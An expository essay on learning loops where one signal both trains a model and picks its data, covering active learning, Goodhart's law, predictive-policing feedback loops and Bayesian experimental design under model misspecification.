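# Learning loops in which one signal both updates the model and chooses its data

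## One signal with two jobs

Active learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program chooses the examples it learns from. The program typically starts with a large pile of unlabeled items, such as news headlines, and a person who will label any of them for a price. It picks an item, the person labels it, and the program revises its model and picks again. A common rule, and perhaps the simplest, is to pick the item whose label the model predicts with the least confidence. Some programs also use this confidence to decide when to stop, and finish once it is high for every item left in the pile.

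Such a program can end up confident and wrong, as a small example in Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* shows. The items lie along a line, and the model is a single cut point that labels everything to its left minus and everything to its right plus. Most items sit in two big groups at the far ends, so a random first batch probably comes entirely from those. The program places its cut somewhere in the middle, then repeatedly requests the label of an item near the cut and shifts the cut a little. It never requests labels from a small group off to the left whose correct label is plus, because that group lies well away from the cut. The program therefore remains "mistakenly confident" that the whole group is minus. Even with unlimited labels, the cut settles in a worse place than the best one available.

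This program is a closed learning loop, in which the model influences which data it receives and those data then change the model. It also uses a shared signal, a single internal quantity used both to revise the model and to choose the next data. Here the shared signal is uncertainty. In curiosity-driven programs it is often prediction error, and in some language models that train on their own answers it is agreement among those answers. People do something similar when they stop testing a belief because they already feel sure of it.

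### The loop in four steps

The picking rule in Dasgupta's case is known as uncertainty sampling. The name comes from Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, who wanted to sort newswire headlines by topic without paying people to read hundreds of thousands of them. Their procedure has the four steps that every closed loop with a shared signal goes through:

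1. The learner fits a model to the labels it has so far.
2. It applies the model to the unlabeled cases and computes a signal for each one, in this case how unsure the model is.
3. An acquisition rule, the procedure by which the learner chooses what to observe, ask or generate next, picks cases on the strength of that signal.
4. The labels come back, and an update rule, the procedure by which new data change the model, produces the model for the next round.

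The two jobs can conflict. The model estimates the probability *p* that a headline belongs to the topic, and the true answer *y* is 1 if it belongs and 0 if it does not. The acquisition rule picks headlines with *p* near 0.5. In logistic regression, which supplied the last stage of Lewis and Gale's classifier, the fit also depends on *p*, because each labeled headline contributes to the parameter update in proportion to the gap *y* − *p*. A headline with *y* = 1 and *p* close to 0 would therefore have a large effect on the parameters, but it would be among the last that the rule would pick.

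Lewis and Gale started each run with three headlines known to belong to the topic, then added four at a time for 249 rounds, labeling 999 headlines from a pool of 319,463. For most of their ten topics, random sampling needed 100,000 labels or more to do as well as uncertainty sampling did with fewer than 1,000, and the largest reduction in labels was about 500-fold. They warned that a single classifier tends to underestimate its own uncertainty. They also left open when to stop, since there is no straightforward way to estimate how good the classifier is from a sample that wasn't drawn at random.

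Later researchers often used the signal itself to decide when to stop. *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* (2019) describes a "maximum uncertainty" rule, which ends learning when every unlabeled case falls below a chosen level of uncertainty. One of the methods compared in *Hitting the Target* (2021) estimates a classifier's score from the classifier's own uncertainty. By contrast, *A Method for Stopping Active Learning Based on Stabilizing Predictions* (2014) describes a rule that stops when confidence keeps *dropping*, on the assumption that the model cannot fully explain all the examples. It is less clear how much these rules matter outside research. In *Active Learning Literature Survey*, Settles (2010) reports from experience that the real stopping point is usually economic, and that the money likely runs out well before the learner reaches its own threshold.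 Even then, the signal has chosen the data up to that point.

A learner that works from data somebody else sampled has no third step. In the standard case, the data are independent draws from the population in which the model will be used, so each kind of case is labeled in proportion to how common it is, however confident the model is about it. A random sample from Dasgupta's line would keep turning up members of the overlooked group. The model might still be poor, but its predictions would not affect which data it received, as they do in active learning. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) observe in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* that active learning methods use the model both to fit the data and to select them, so a faulty model harms both the fit and the selection.

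### What a model cannot tell apart

The faults that matter most here come from what a model leaves out. Suppose a commuter wants to know how often the morning bus runs late, and believes that the weather determines this. The commuter keeps a notebook with one column for wet mornings and one for dry mornings. These columns are the model's partition, which divides situations into groups and treats all the situations in a group as the same. Each group is called a cell. This model has two cells and consists of two numbers, the chance of a late bus on a wet morning and the chance on a dry one.

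Now suppose the bus also runs late far more often when schools are in session, because there is more traffic. The school term is then an unrepresented distinction, a difference that affects outcomes but the partition does not record. A wet morning in August and one in October go into the same column.

This makes the commuter's model misspecified, meaning that none of its possible settings matches the process producing the data. There are four rates of lateness (wet or dry, term or holiday), and no two numbers can reproduce all four. In Tang and colleagues' formal definition, a model is misspecified when *f*\*, the true relation between inputs and outputs, lies outside *F*, the set of all relations the model can express by varying its parameters. Omitted variables, such as the school term, are one common cause. A model can also be misspecified because its assumptions about the noise in the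 data are wrong, or because its form is too simple, like a straight line fitted to a curve.

Misspecification is different from ordinary ignorance. After a dry spell, the commuter can see that the notebook covers only a few wet mornings. The chance of a late bus in the wet is then a known unknown, a quantity that the model includes but that the commuter doesn't yet have enough data to estimate. An uncertainty signal is good at finding gaps of this kind, and a commuter who follows it will watch the bus on the next few wet mornings. It is not good at revealing that the commuter should ask how often the bus is late on wet mornings *in term*, because the notebook has no place for that question. Jethava (2019), in *On weighted uncertainty sampling in active learning*, uses the established term "unknown unknowns" for a related problem, in which a trained model's predictions are misleading because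 of bias in the training data, a change between training and use, or some other factor.

If the commuter does all this watching in August, both numbers settle around the holiday rates. Each new morning reduces the uncertainty in its column by about as much as a morning in October would have, so the signal gives no reason to wait for October. A commuter who stops recording at the end of August, when both columns have settled, has no data from term time.

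### Goodhart's law

The commuter wants accurate predictions but can only compute how firm the estimates are. Firmness is a proxy, something measured in place of what is wanted. The economist Charles Goodhart gave a well-known warning about relying on proxies at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. In a bibliography of its own research, the Reserve Bank of Australia identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first to refer to what became Goodhart's law, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. Central banks had begun to base policy on whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. According to the first-person account reproduced in the blog post *Goodhart's law*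 (2018), Goodhart intended the law as "a humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation.

The law is loose enough to cover several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four of them.

- Regressional: anyone who selects for a high score on an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in the score. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone, to take an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), will get a team that plays less well than its height suggests.
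- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Wind gauges may read too low in winds beyond their design limits, so the highest readings are a poor guide to damage.
- Causal: the person using the proxy intervenes in a way that changes its relation to the goal. A teacher who alters grades raises the grades without teaching anybody anything.
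- Adversarial: another agent, with different goals, exploits the proxy. British authorities in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

A shared signal can produce the regressional, extremal and causal variants of Goodhart's law on its own. The regressional variant is fairly mild but nearly unavoidable. A rule that picks the highest-scoring case out of thousands will tend to pick cases whose scores are too high by chance, so the model will learn less from their labels than the scores predicted.

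The extremal variant is more serious. Low uncertainty may be a good sign of low error among the randomly drawn cases at the start. But once uncertainty is near zero everywhere, the remaining errors are mostly wrong predictions made with high confidence, so a stopping rule relies on the signal when it is least informative.

In the causal variant, gathering data changes the signal directly. Ten more mornings in August make the commuter more confident in the estimates, whether or not the estimates get closer to the October rates. The adversarial variant needs a second agent. A lone learner does not have one, but the people who supply its data may have reasons to mislead it.

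Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who deliberately optimizes a metric, but a loop puts the same pressure on its signal without any intent. The acquisition rule selects data where uncertainty is highest, and the new labels usually lower it there, so choosing data itself pushes the signal down. The next round then moves to wherever uncertainty is now highest.

How much harm follows depends on the gap between proxy and goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the proxy is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form holds depends on how the gap is distributed, and that long tails (a real chance of very large gaps) favor the strong form. In a learning loop, the weak form would mean wasted labels, and the strong form would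 mean a model that gets worse while its signal improves.

### Three faults that are easy to confuse

A signal can be wrong even when it doesn't choose its data. A weather forecaster is badly calibrated if it rains on only 70 percent of the days given a 90 percent chance of rain. But the forecasts don't affect the weather, so anyone who keeps a tally of both will discover the problem.

A sample can be biased even when no signal chose it. A telephone survey at noon on weekdays misses people who are at work, whatever the pollster believes about them. If the pollster knows roughly who is missing, weighting the answers can often correct the bias, and Tang and colleagues note that such reweighting has also proven effective in machine learning. A biased sample is not always bad. *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* (2018) reviews cases where a subset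 chosen by uncertainty gave lower error than random sampling on *all* the data, and others where it did far worse than random sampling.

The problem is different when one signal is used both to assess the model and to choose its data. If the model is wrongly confident about a group of cases, the acquisition rule skips that group, so the model gets no labels that could correct it and the signal stays low. Examining the signal more closely will not reveal the error, but a held-out audit can. This audit measures the learner's error on a fixed set of cases that it neither chooses nor trains on. Lewis and Gale measured their 500-fold saving on such a set, a random sample of 51,991 headlines with known topics. A newsroom using the same method to avoid labeling would not have had this set.

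Data chosen this way also depend on the model that chose them. Lowell and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, found that a new model trained on data selected by an earlier one did not consistently beat a model trained on a random sample. In the older results that Settles surveys, some selected datasets transferred well to other kinds of model and some did not. Settles advises considering random sampling, at least for pilot studies, when nobody yet knows which model or features suit the task.

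### Why designers use a shared signal anyway

Labels take a lot of human time to produce. According to a figure Settles cites, marking up the individual sounds in recorded speech can take 400 times as long as the recording, or nearly seven hours for one minute of speech. Measuring a model's uncertainty takes no human time or outside labels, because the model produces the number along with its prediction.

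The signal also directs effort to the examples predicted to improve the model. This matters most when the interesting cases are rare. Lewis and Gale point out that if one text in a thousand belongs to a topic and the budget covers 500 labels, a random sample will usually contain no examples of the topic. The signal can also help when the classes are balanced. In a test that Settles reports, a program learning to tell baseball documents from hockey ones reached 81 percent accuracy after 30 labels chosen by uncertainty, compared with 73 percent after 30 chosen at random.

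In theory the gains can be larger still. If a cut point on Dasgupta's line did separate every minus from every plus, the learner could ask about the middle item, discard the half that the answer settles, and repeat. This binary search would need about 20 labels where random sampling would need a million. But it depends on such a cut point existing, and 20 labels clustered ever closer around one spot are unlikely to reveal that there isn't one.

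## How the loop hides distinctions the model does not make

### A learner that sorts by color

A learner can follow its signal exactly, meet its stopping rule and still miss the most useful fact in its data. The example below uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

Every object in a warehouse has a color, red or blue, and a shape, square or circle. The learner can test any object, and each test gives 1 or 0. Red squares always give 1 and red circles always give 0, and 80 percent of the red objects are squares. Blue objects of either shape give 1 or 0 with equal probability. The learner records outcomes by color only, so its partition has two cells, and its model is two averages that settle near 0.8 for red and 0.5 for blue.

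An outcome that is 1 with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which comes to 0.16 for red and 0.25 for blue. The learner's signal is

*v* = variance ÷ number of observations

The quantity *v* is the square of the standard error, the usual measure of how far an average is likely to be from its true value, and it shrinks as observations accumulate. Both rules use *v*. The acquisition rule tests an object of whichever color has the larger *v*, and the update rule reconsiders a cell only while its *v* exceeds 0.005. Red reaches that threshold after 32 observations, since 0.16 ÷ 32 = 0.005, and blue reaches it after 50. A real learner would have to estimate the variances from its own results, so the counts would vary somewhat from run to run.

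| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Variance | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Observations before learning stops | 32 | 50 |
| Squared error per prediction at that point | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Squared error if the model also recorded shape | 0 | 0.25 |

(The errors leave out the 0.005 that comes from not knowing the averages exactly.)

The learner spent 50 of its 82 tests on blue objects, where there was nothing to learn beyond the average. For red objects, it always predicts 0.8, which is off by 0.2 for squares and 0.8 for circles, giving a mean squared error of 0.16. Splitting the red cell by shape would remove this error, but the learner has closed the cell. A stricter threshold would not help. If it were ten times lower, the learner would test 320 red objects and 500 blue ones, and the red error would still be 0.16.

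The learner had already encountered all the evidence it needed. About six of its 32 red objects were circles. If it had recorded their shapes, its data would have shown that every circle gave 0 and every square gave 1. If shape made no difference, the chance of all six zeros falling on the six circles would be about one in 900,000.

### Why noise and missing structure look the same

By the law of total variance, the variance inside a cell is the sum of two parts: noise, which is the variation among objects of the same kind, and the variance due to differences between the kinds that the cell lumps together. For red objects, the noise is 0 and the difference between shapes contributes all 0.16, while for blue objects, the noise is 0.25 and shape contributes nothing. The learner computes only the total and divides it by a count that goes up whichever source the variance has.

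A better calculation on the same records could not separate the two either. If every red object in a second warehouse had an 80 percent chance of giving 1, whatever its shape, randomly drawn red objects would produce the same kind of record in both warehouses, with about four ones to every zero. Measurements on a finer scale might give a hint, because two kinds of object can produce two separate clusters of values, but the variance of 0s and 1s depends only on their average, so it gives no such hint.

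### When the hidden kind stops arriving

So far the learner has picked objects by color alone, so circles have still appeared at their natural rate, one in every five red objects. Many loops also stop collecting examples of the kind that the model does not distinguish, a form of starvation.

Let *q* be the hidden kind's share of the data in a cell, and let Δ be the difference between the two kinds' average outcomes. The cell's single average is (1 − *q*)Δ away from the hidden kind's average and *q*Δ away from the other kind's. Squaring these distances and weighting each by its kind's share gives *q*(1 − *q*)Δ², which is how much a split would reduce the squared error on the collected data. This reduction therefore measures the evidence in the data for making the split. In the red cell it is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.16. In the blue cell it is zero for any mix of shapes, because Δ is 0.

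Now suppose the learner prefers objects that give 1 and stops ordering from a supplier whose objects often give 0. If that supplier made most of the circles, the learner will see few of them, even though its rules don't involve shape. If one circle in twelve still reaches the learner, along with all the squares, *q* falls to 0.02. Δ is still 1, so the evidence for a split falls from 0.16 to about 0.02.

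The red cell's variance is now also about 0.02, so *v* passes the threshold after four observations instead of 32, and there is a 92 percent chance that none of the four is a circle. The red average rises to about 0.98. If the learner later has to make predictions for the whole warehouse, where a fifth of red objects are still circles, its squared error on red objects will be about 0.19, up from 0.16. The model has become worse while its own measure of error has fallen by a factor of eight, as in the strong form of Goodhart's law.

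*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) gives the general rule as it applies to an AI design in which a fast predictor decides which candidate actions the system executes. A candidate's share of the training data is proportional to its share of all candidates multiplied by its chance of being executed. In the worst case, a low score keeps a candidate out of the data altogether, as happened to the overlooked group on Dasgupta's line. Adding randomness to the choice does not necessarily help. In that design, candidates below a cutoff have no chance of being executed, so randomness only affects which of the candidates above it are chosen.

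Lenders face the same problem, because they learn whether people repay only from the applicants they accept. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) includes a toy case in which every model in a range accepts only cases with *x* = 1, all of which have the good outcome, *y* = 1. The accepted cases then contain no failures to learn from, and *q* is zero. For a group, *q* can also fall to zero gradually over repeated rounds. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a "sampling feedback loop," in which a model's decisions shrink a population's share of the next training set, in extreme cases to zero.

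Whether a starved item eventually turns up by luck depends on how fast its share shrinks. *NOVA* (2026) analyzes a system that generates candidates, scores them and shifts its output toward the high scorers. It proves that as long as an item remains undiscovered and some rival outscores it by a fixed margin, the item's share relative to the rival falls by at least a constant factor each round. Shares that shrink this fast have a finite sum over infinitely many rounds, so the system has a nonzero chance of never producing the item. For instance, suppose the system generates ten candidates a round, and the item starts at a thousandth of its rival's share and loses a tenth of that ratio each round. The proof then implies at least a 90 percent chance that the item never appears.

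### A ceiling on what a finer partition can gain

If a learner could estimate the benefit of splitting each cell, it could focus on the cells where splitting helps most. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) derive a limit on that benefit in *LiSA*. LiSA is a guardrail, a program that allows or refuses actions that AI agents propose, and it learns from mistakes that users report. Its broad rules work like cells because each recommends the same decision for every case it covers.

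Let *z* be such a cell, Pr(*z*) the share of all cases that fall in it, and η the fraction of those cases that the guardrail ought to refuse. If one decision has to cover the whole cell, the best choice is the majority's, and it is wrong for the minority. A finer partition can at most correct those mistakes, so

gain from refining *z* ≤ Pr(*z*) × min{η, 1 − η}

The bound counts wrong decisions instead of squared errors, so to apply it to the warehouse, suppose half the objects are red and the learner must predict either 0 or 1. The bound is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for red and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for blue. Splitting red by shape achieves the full 0.1, but splitting blue achieves nothing. A learner that refined the cell with the highest bound would therefore start with blue, as it did when using *v*.

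Kim and colleagues state that the bound ranks cells and does not guarantee any gain. They prove that picking the cells with the highest values maximizes the *upper limit* on the total improvement, assuming that every refinement takes the same resources and none affects another. A learner can compute this limit from the outcomes in a cell alone, but to compute *q*(1 − *q*)Δ² it must already know which objects are of the hidden kind. Starvation also lowers the limit. Once circles make up 2 percent of the red data, the maximum apparent gain from splitting red drops from 0.2 to 0.02 per red object.

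LiSA partly avoids this problem by keeping a description of each reported case. It groups similar cases and writes narrower rules for groups in which some cases call for "allow" and others for "refuse." In simulated deployments on three sets of privacy and safety problems, removing the narrower rules lowered the average macro-F1, a score that gives both decisions equal weight, from 0.962 to 0.931 out of 1. The missing distinctions therefore mattered, and LiSA could recover many of them because it had kept the details. However, the simulation provided generous feedback, with a report on every mistake LiSA made. LiSA also writes no narrower rule for a group whose reports all carry the same label.

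LiSA also has a small closed loop. A broad rule influences decisions only after enough cases have supported it, about five if none contradict it. Later cases add evidence about a rule only when the guardrail uses that rule. Kim and colleagues note that their guarantee for the support check doesn't cover how earlier decisions affect later evidence.

### Patrols that produce their own records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, and police departments use the forecasts to direct patrols. The patrols then find crimes, which go into the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models this loop mathematically to explain why police may keep returning to the same neighborhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

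The model is an urn of colored balls representing recorded crime in a town with two districts, A and B, and one police officer. The urn holds a red ball for every recorded incident in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the matching district. If the patrol finds a crime, the officer adds another ball of the same color. The number of balls of each color is the shared signal, since it both estimates crime in each district and sets the odds of patrolling each one. The model does not distinguish a district with little crime from one with few visits.

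Suppose that a visit to either district finds a crime 10 percent of the time, and the records start at 60 for A and 40 for B. Over the next 1,000 days, the officer will make about 600 visits to A and 400 to B, and add about 60 new records for A and 40 for B. The new data seem to confirm the old split, although a tally of crimes *per visit* would show 10 percent in both districts.

A's expected share stays at 60 percent after every step. The next record belongs to A with probability 0.6, so A's expected share becomes (0.6 × 61 + 0.4 × 60) ÷ 101, which is still 0.6. Ensign and colleagues cite a known result that the long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 whose shape here depends only on the starting counts. If A starts with 60 records and B with 40, the long-run share will usually be within about five points of 60 percent. If they start with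 only 6 and 4, the average is the same but the spread is much wider, and B has about a one in four chance of ending up with more patrols than A. The evidence doesn't pull the share back toward the correct 50 percent in either case.

When crime rates are unequal, the loop keeps shifting patrols toward the area with more crime. If a visit finds a crime 10 percent of the time in A and 11 percent in B, B's share of the new records is always slightly higher than its share of the old ones, so its total share keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues show that B's share of the patrols goes to 100 percent with probability 1, although their goal of matching patrols to crime would give B about 52 percent.

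This result describes the long run, which can be very long. On its average course, such an urn starting with 50 records for each district needs about 7,000 more records, or some 67,000 visits, before B holds 60 percent of the records. Reaching 90 percent would take more than a hundred billion records. The takeover is much quicker when the rates differ more or when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues ran a version in which each record had a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day, using figures from an earlier simulation of drug crime in Oakland, California. The two busiest regions started with 609 and 379 records and had estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. In proportion to crime, the first should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days it came to receive all of them.

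Reports from residents weaken the effect, because people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reports match the true crime rates and count as much as the incidents police discover, Ensign and colleagues' formula for the version without expiry gives the busier Oakland region about 60 percent of patrols. That is much closer to the correct share of 56.7 percent than 100 percent is, but more data doesn't remove the remaining error.

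### Correcting for where the patrols went

Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding records from a district in proportion to how often police go there. If patrols visit district A on 90 percent of days and district B on the other 10 percent, the department ignores 90 percent of the incidents they discover in A and 10 percent of those they discover in B. If each visit to either district has a 10 percent chance of discovering an incident, 1,000 days produce about 90 records in A and 10 in B, and the department keeps about nine from each.

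In the urn, an officer who finds a crime draws a second ball and adds the new record only if that ball is the other district's color. If *a* and *b* are the current shares of districts A and B, the chance of adding a record for A is *a* × (A's crime rate) × *b*, and the chance for B is *b* × (B's crime rate) × *a*. Both chances include the factor *ab*, so new records arrive in the same ratio as the crime rates. Survey statisticians have long used a similar method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which gives less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled.

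The correction changes the data going into the software, so a police department could use it without access to the program's code. Ensign and colleagues tested it in simulations of PredPol, a commercial system that assumes each crime raises the risk of more crimes nearby, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. Across 300 simulated years, the uncorrected forecasts varied wildly from run to run and did not settle at the right ratio. The corrected forecasts hovered around that ratio but were still noisy.

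In the example above, the correction makes the department discard 82 of every 100 records. It also requires police to keep visiting both districts, since a district they never visit produces no records to reweight. Most importantly, visits must turn up crime in proportion to how much there is. Ensign and colleagues call this one of their most crucial assumptions and warn that the correction might not work without it. If crimes in A happen on the street and crimes in B happen indoors, the corrected records will still overstate A's share.

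### Later tests and objections

Later simulations support the main results, but whether and how fast the runaway happens varies considerably with the forecasting method. *Bias in algorithms* (2022), a report by the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), describes one such simulation with two invented districts. When patrols followed recorded crime and the true rates were equal, an initial split of 20 to 80 persisted, as the urn model predicts. When the rates were unequal and residents reported little or no crime, the allocation ran away.

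The simulation then replaced the simple proportional rule with naive Bayes, a basic machine-learning classifier. Even with equal rates, one district had every patrol after about 40 weeks. When the patrols also started out equal, chance determined which district ended up with all of them. Each district did so in five of the ten runs, and it took anywhere from 75 weeks to more than 400. A department that uses a different forecasting rule therefore has little reason to expect the loop to be as slow as it is in the urn model. FRA lists Ensign and colleagues' correction among the possible remedies, and found some success with limits that keep a forecast from becoming too extreme.

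Real crime patterns change, which the urn model leaves out. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols using Baltimore crime records in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*. They compared PredPol's method with simpler maps of past crime under eight sets of conditions. With PredPol, patrols became more uneven across neighborhoods in all eight, even after allowing for differences in crime. When reported crime shifted to a new area, though, patrols gradually followed, and the imbalance could shrink for a while before growing again. PredPol also had the highest average accuracy in seven of the eight sets, so a feedback loop does not by itself make a system worse than the alternative. However, the simulation treats recorded crime as all crime and assumes that patrols do not deter crime.

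Semsar and colleagues also describe a 2022 experiment by Chapman and colleagues that isolates the feedback more directly. PredPol's method produced hot spots from invented crimes scattered at random, but none when the experimenters removed the feedback. Semsar and colleagues question how much the forecasting model contributed, since police in the simulation could visit only ten regions, and that limit might have created hot spots under any ranking.

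Companies that sell such software have made the more basic objection that their systems don't work like the urn. According to Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, PredPol has stated that it uses neither arrests nor drug offenses, and the makers of HunchLab, a rival product, have stated that their crime data come from victims' reports. Supporters add that patrols are meant to prevent crime, so more patrols need not produce more records. There is some evidence for this from a trial in Pittsburgh, where 20,000 patrols of predicted hot spots led to only four arrests, and serious violent crime fell by 34 percent in the temporary hot spots. But a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of a reduction in crime. If patrols rarely add to the records, the loop that Ensign and colleagues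 describe is weak.

Victims report a larger share of crimes in some places than in others, and a model that uses their reports may also fail to represent this difference. Akpinar and colleagues simulated a forecasting system for Bogotá, Colombia, that used only victims' reports, with reporting rates taken from a survey of about 10,000 residents. Predicted hot spots moved away from districts with high crime and low reporting, toward districts with medium or high crime and high reporting. Patrols had not influenced the data, so discarding records in proportion to patrols would not have helped. To correct for this, a department would need each district's reporting rate, which its own files do not contain. Surveys can estimate these rates, but the main one in the United States publishes them for the country as a whole and for urban, suburban and rural areas, not for the districts of a city.

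## Choosing experiments with a model that is wrong

Police patrols exist to prevent crime as well as to record it, so their records were unlikely to be a representative sample. In a laboratory, the only reason to choose one measurement over another is to learn more. A pharmacologist studying how quickly a drug leaves the blood can take only so many samples, and wants each one to be as informative as possible. Bayesian optimal experimental design is a form of active learning that chooses experiments for this purpose. The learner uses its model to calculate how much it expects to learn from each possible experiment, runs the best one, updates the model and repeats. If the model is wrong, the estimates of how much each experiment would teach the learner will also be wrong.

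### What an experiment is worth to a model

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible setting θ of its model and revises these probabilities as data arrive. For an experiment ξ with outcome *y*, the usual measure of value is the expected information gain:

EIG(ξ) = E[log *p*(*y* | θ, ξ) − log *p*(*y* | ξ)]

The first probability is the chance of the outcome if θ is the correct setting. The second is the average of that chance over all settings, with each setting weighted by its current probability. The difference tends to be large when the settings make definite but conflicting predictions, because the outcome will then rule out some settings. E is the average over settings and outcomes.

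Every term comes from the model. The settings are the ones it can represent, with their current probabilities. The outcomes are the ones it predicts, because nobody has run the experiment yet, and their probabilities depend partly on how much noise the model assumes.

Suppose the commuter's notebook has established that buses are late on 50 percent of dry mornings, while the rate on wet mornings is equally likely to be 20 or 80 percent. The model gives a 50 percent chance of a late bus on either kind of morning, so uncertainty sampling would rate them equally. The expected information gain is 0.28 bits for a wet morning and zero for a dry one, because another dry morning would not change the model. A learner using this measure would therefore choose wet mornings, which is an improvement over the learner that used most of its tests on blue objects.

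But suppose that on dry mornings the bus is always late during term and never late in the holidays. The expected information gain is still zero, because the model treats all of this variation as chance and the formula subtracts whatever the model treats as chance.

David MacKay's *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection* (1992) discusses three criteria for choosing data, which differ in what the data should give information about. All three assume that the set of hypotheses is correct, which MacKay writes "may prove to be their main weakness."

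### How a precise estimate can be a bad one

A small calculation, adapted from an example in Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, shows how this weakness leads to errors. The true relation is *y* = *x*², plus some noise, for *x* between 0 and 1. The learner assumes a straight line through zero, *y* = β*x*, and has to estimate β. If *S* is the current variance of β and σ² is the variance of the noise, the expected information gain works out to

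EIG(*x*) = ½ log(1 + *Sx*²/σ²)

This is always largest at *x* = 1, so the learner takes every measurement there. It estimates β as 1, and its mean squared error over the whole range is 0.033. A learner that measured at random points would estimate β as 0.75, with an error of 0.0125. The learner that chose its data has 2.7 times the error, but for the same number of measurements its variance of β is about a third as large, so it is doing better by its own measure.

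If the model had the correct form, *y* = β*x*², measuring only at *x* = 1 would work very well, because the learner would find that β is 1 and predict correctly everywhere. This choice of data is harmful only when the model is wrong.

The results also don't affect where this learner measures. Sloman and colleagues point out that for models like this one, which are linear in their parameters and assume a fixed amount of noise, an experimenter could work out the whole sequence of measurements before taking the first one. No result would lead the learner to measure at *x* = 0.5, where its prediction is twice the true value.

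Their simulations confirm the pattern. The data came from a quadratic curve, and the learner fitted a straight line, a quadratic or a cubic, using 100 measurements in each of 1,000 simulated experiments. The quadratic and the cubic can both reproduce the true curve. With these models, choosing measurements by expected information gain reduced error faster than random sampling did, but both methods ended at the same level. With the straight line, the chosen measurements led to worse predictions than random ones. The excess error grew with the degree of misspecification.

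They found the same thing in a less artificial setting, a simulated study of risky choice. Psychologists use these methods in such studies to select which gambles to offer people. The learner's model was expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice. When the simulated people followed that theory, adaptive selection from 200 gambles worked well. When they followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better, adaptive selection did worse than random selection. Wrong estimates can matter outside the laboratory, since the estimated parameters may represent a patient's impulsivity or appetite for risk.

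Sloman and colleagues also removed the disadvantage by having the straight-line model assume noise with a standard deviation of 1,000 instead of the true 100. The result was nearly identical when they kept the old measurement points and changed only the assumed noise, so better data was not the reason. Part of the effect probably comes from measuring error by the probability that the model gave to each outcome. Under that measure, a tenfold increase in the assumed standard deviation makes the penalty for a given miss a hundred times smaller. The model is less overconfident, which is a real but limited improvement, because its line is not necessarily any closer to the curve. Sloman and colleagues acknowledge that assuming more noise also weakens what a researcher can conclude from limited data.

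### Three parts of the error

Tang and colleagues provide a way to separate the harm done by a wrong model from the harm done by the data it selects. Let *f*\* be the true relation, *f̄* the best approximation that the model can express, and *f̂* the version that the learner has actually reached. Averaged over the cases the learner will face,

error = E[(*f̄* − *f*\*)²] + E[(*f̂* − *f̄*)²] + 2E[(*f̄* − *f*\*)(*f̂* − *f̄*)]

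The first term is the misspecification bias, which more data cannot reduce. The second is the estimation bias, the extra error from not having found the best available version of the model. In the straight-line example, they are 0.0125 and 0.0208. Estimation bias normally shrinks as data accumulate, but it does not shrink here because all the data come from one spot.

The last term, which Tang and colleagues call error amplification or de-amplification, depends on whether the other two errors are in the same direction. If the best version predicts too high, the errors add up when the learner's version predicts even higher and partly cancel when it predicts lower than the best version. In ordinary linear regression the term is zero, so earlier analyses could leave it out.

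The overlooked group on Dasgupta's line is a case where it isn't zero. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) first gave the example, with the following figures.

| Group, from left to right | Share of items | Correct labels | Errors with the best cut | Errors with the learner's cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | Minus | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 5% | Plus | 0 | 5% |
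| Third | 5% | Half minus, then half plus | 2.5% | 0 |
| Fourth | 45% | Plus | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 2.5% | 5% |

The best cut lies between the first two groups. A random starting batch of ten items has about a 60 percent chance of missing the second group entirely. If it does, the learner's cut settles in the middle of the third group, with twice the lowest possible error.

If minus is 0 and plus is 1, the decomposition applies directly. The misspecification bias is 2.5 percent. The two cuts disagree about the whole second group and half of the third, so the estimation bias is 7.5 percent. But in that half of the third group, the learner's cut is right where the best cut is wrong, so the last term is −5 percent. The sum is 2.5 + 7.5 − 5 = 5 percent.

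Dasgupta describes an algorithm that avoids this trap by keeping every cut that is still plausible, instead of only the one that currently fits best. After the first batch, the plausible cuts include all those between the two large groups. Different cuts give the second group different labels, so the learner asks for labels there. The algorithm still chooses data with a signal computed from its own model, but it can eventually reach the 2.5 percent error of the best cut, which is the lowest error possible with this kind of model.

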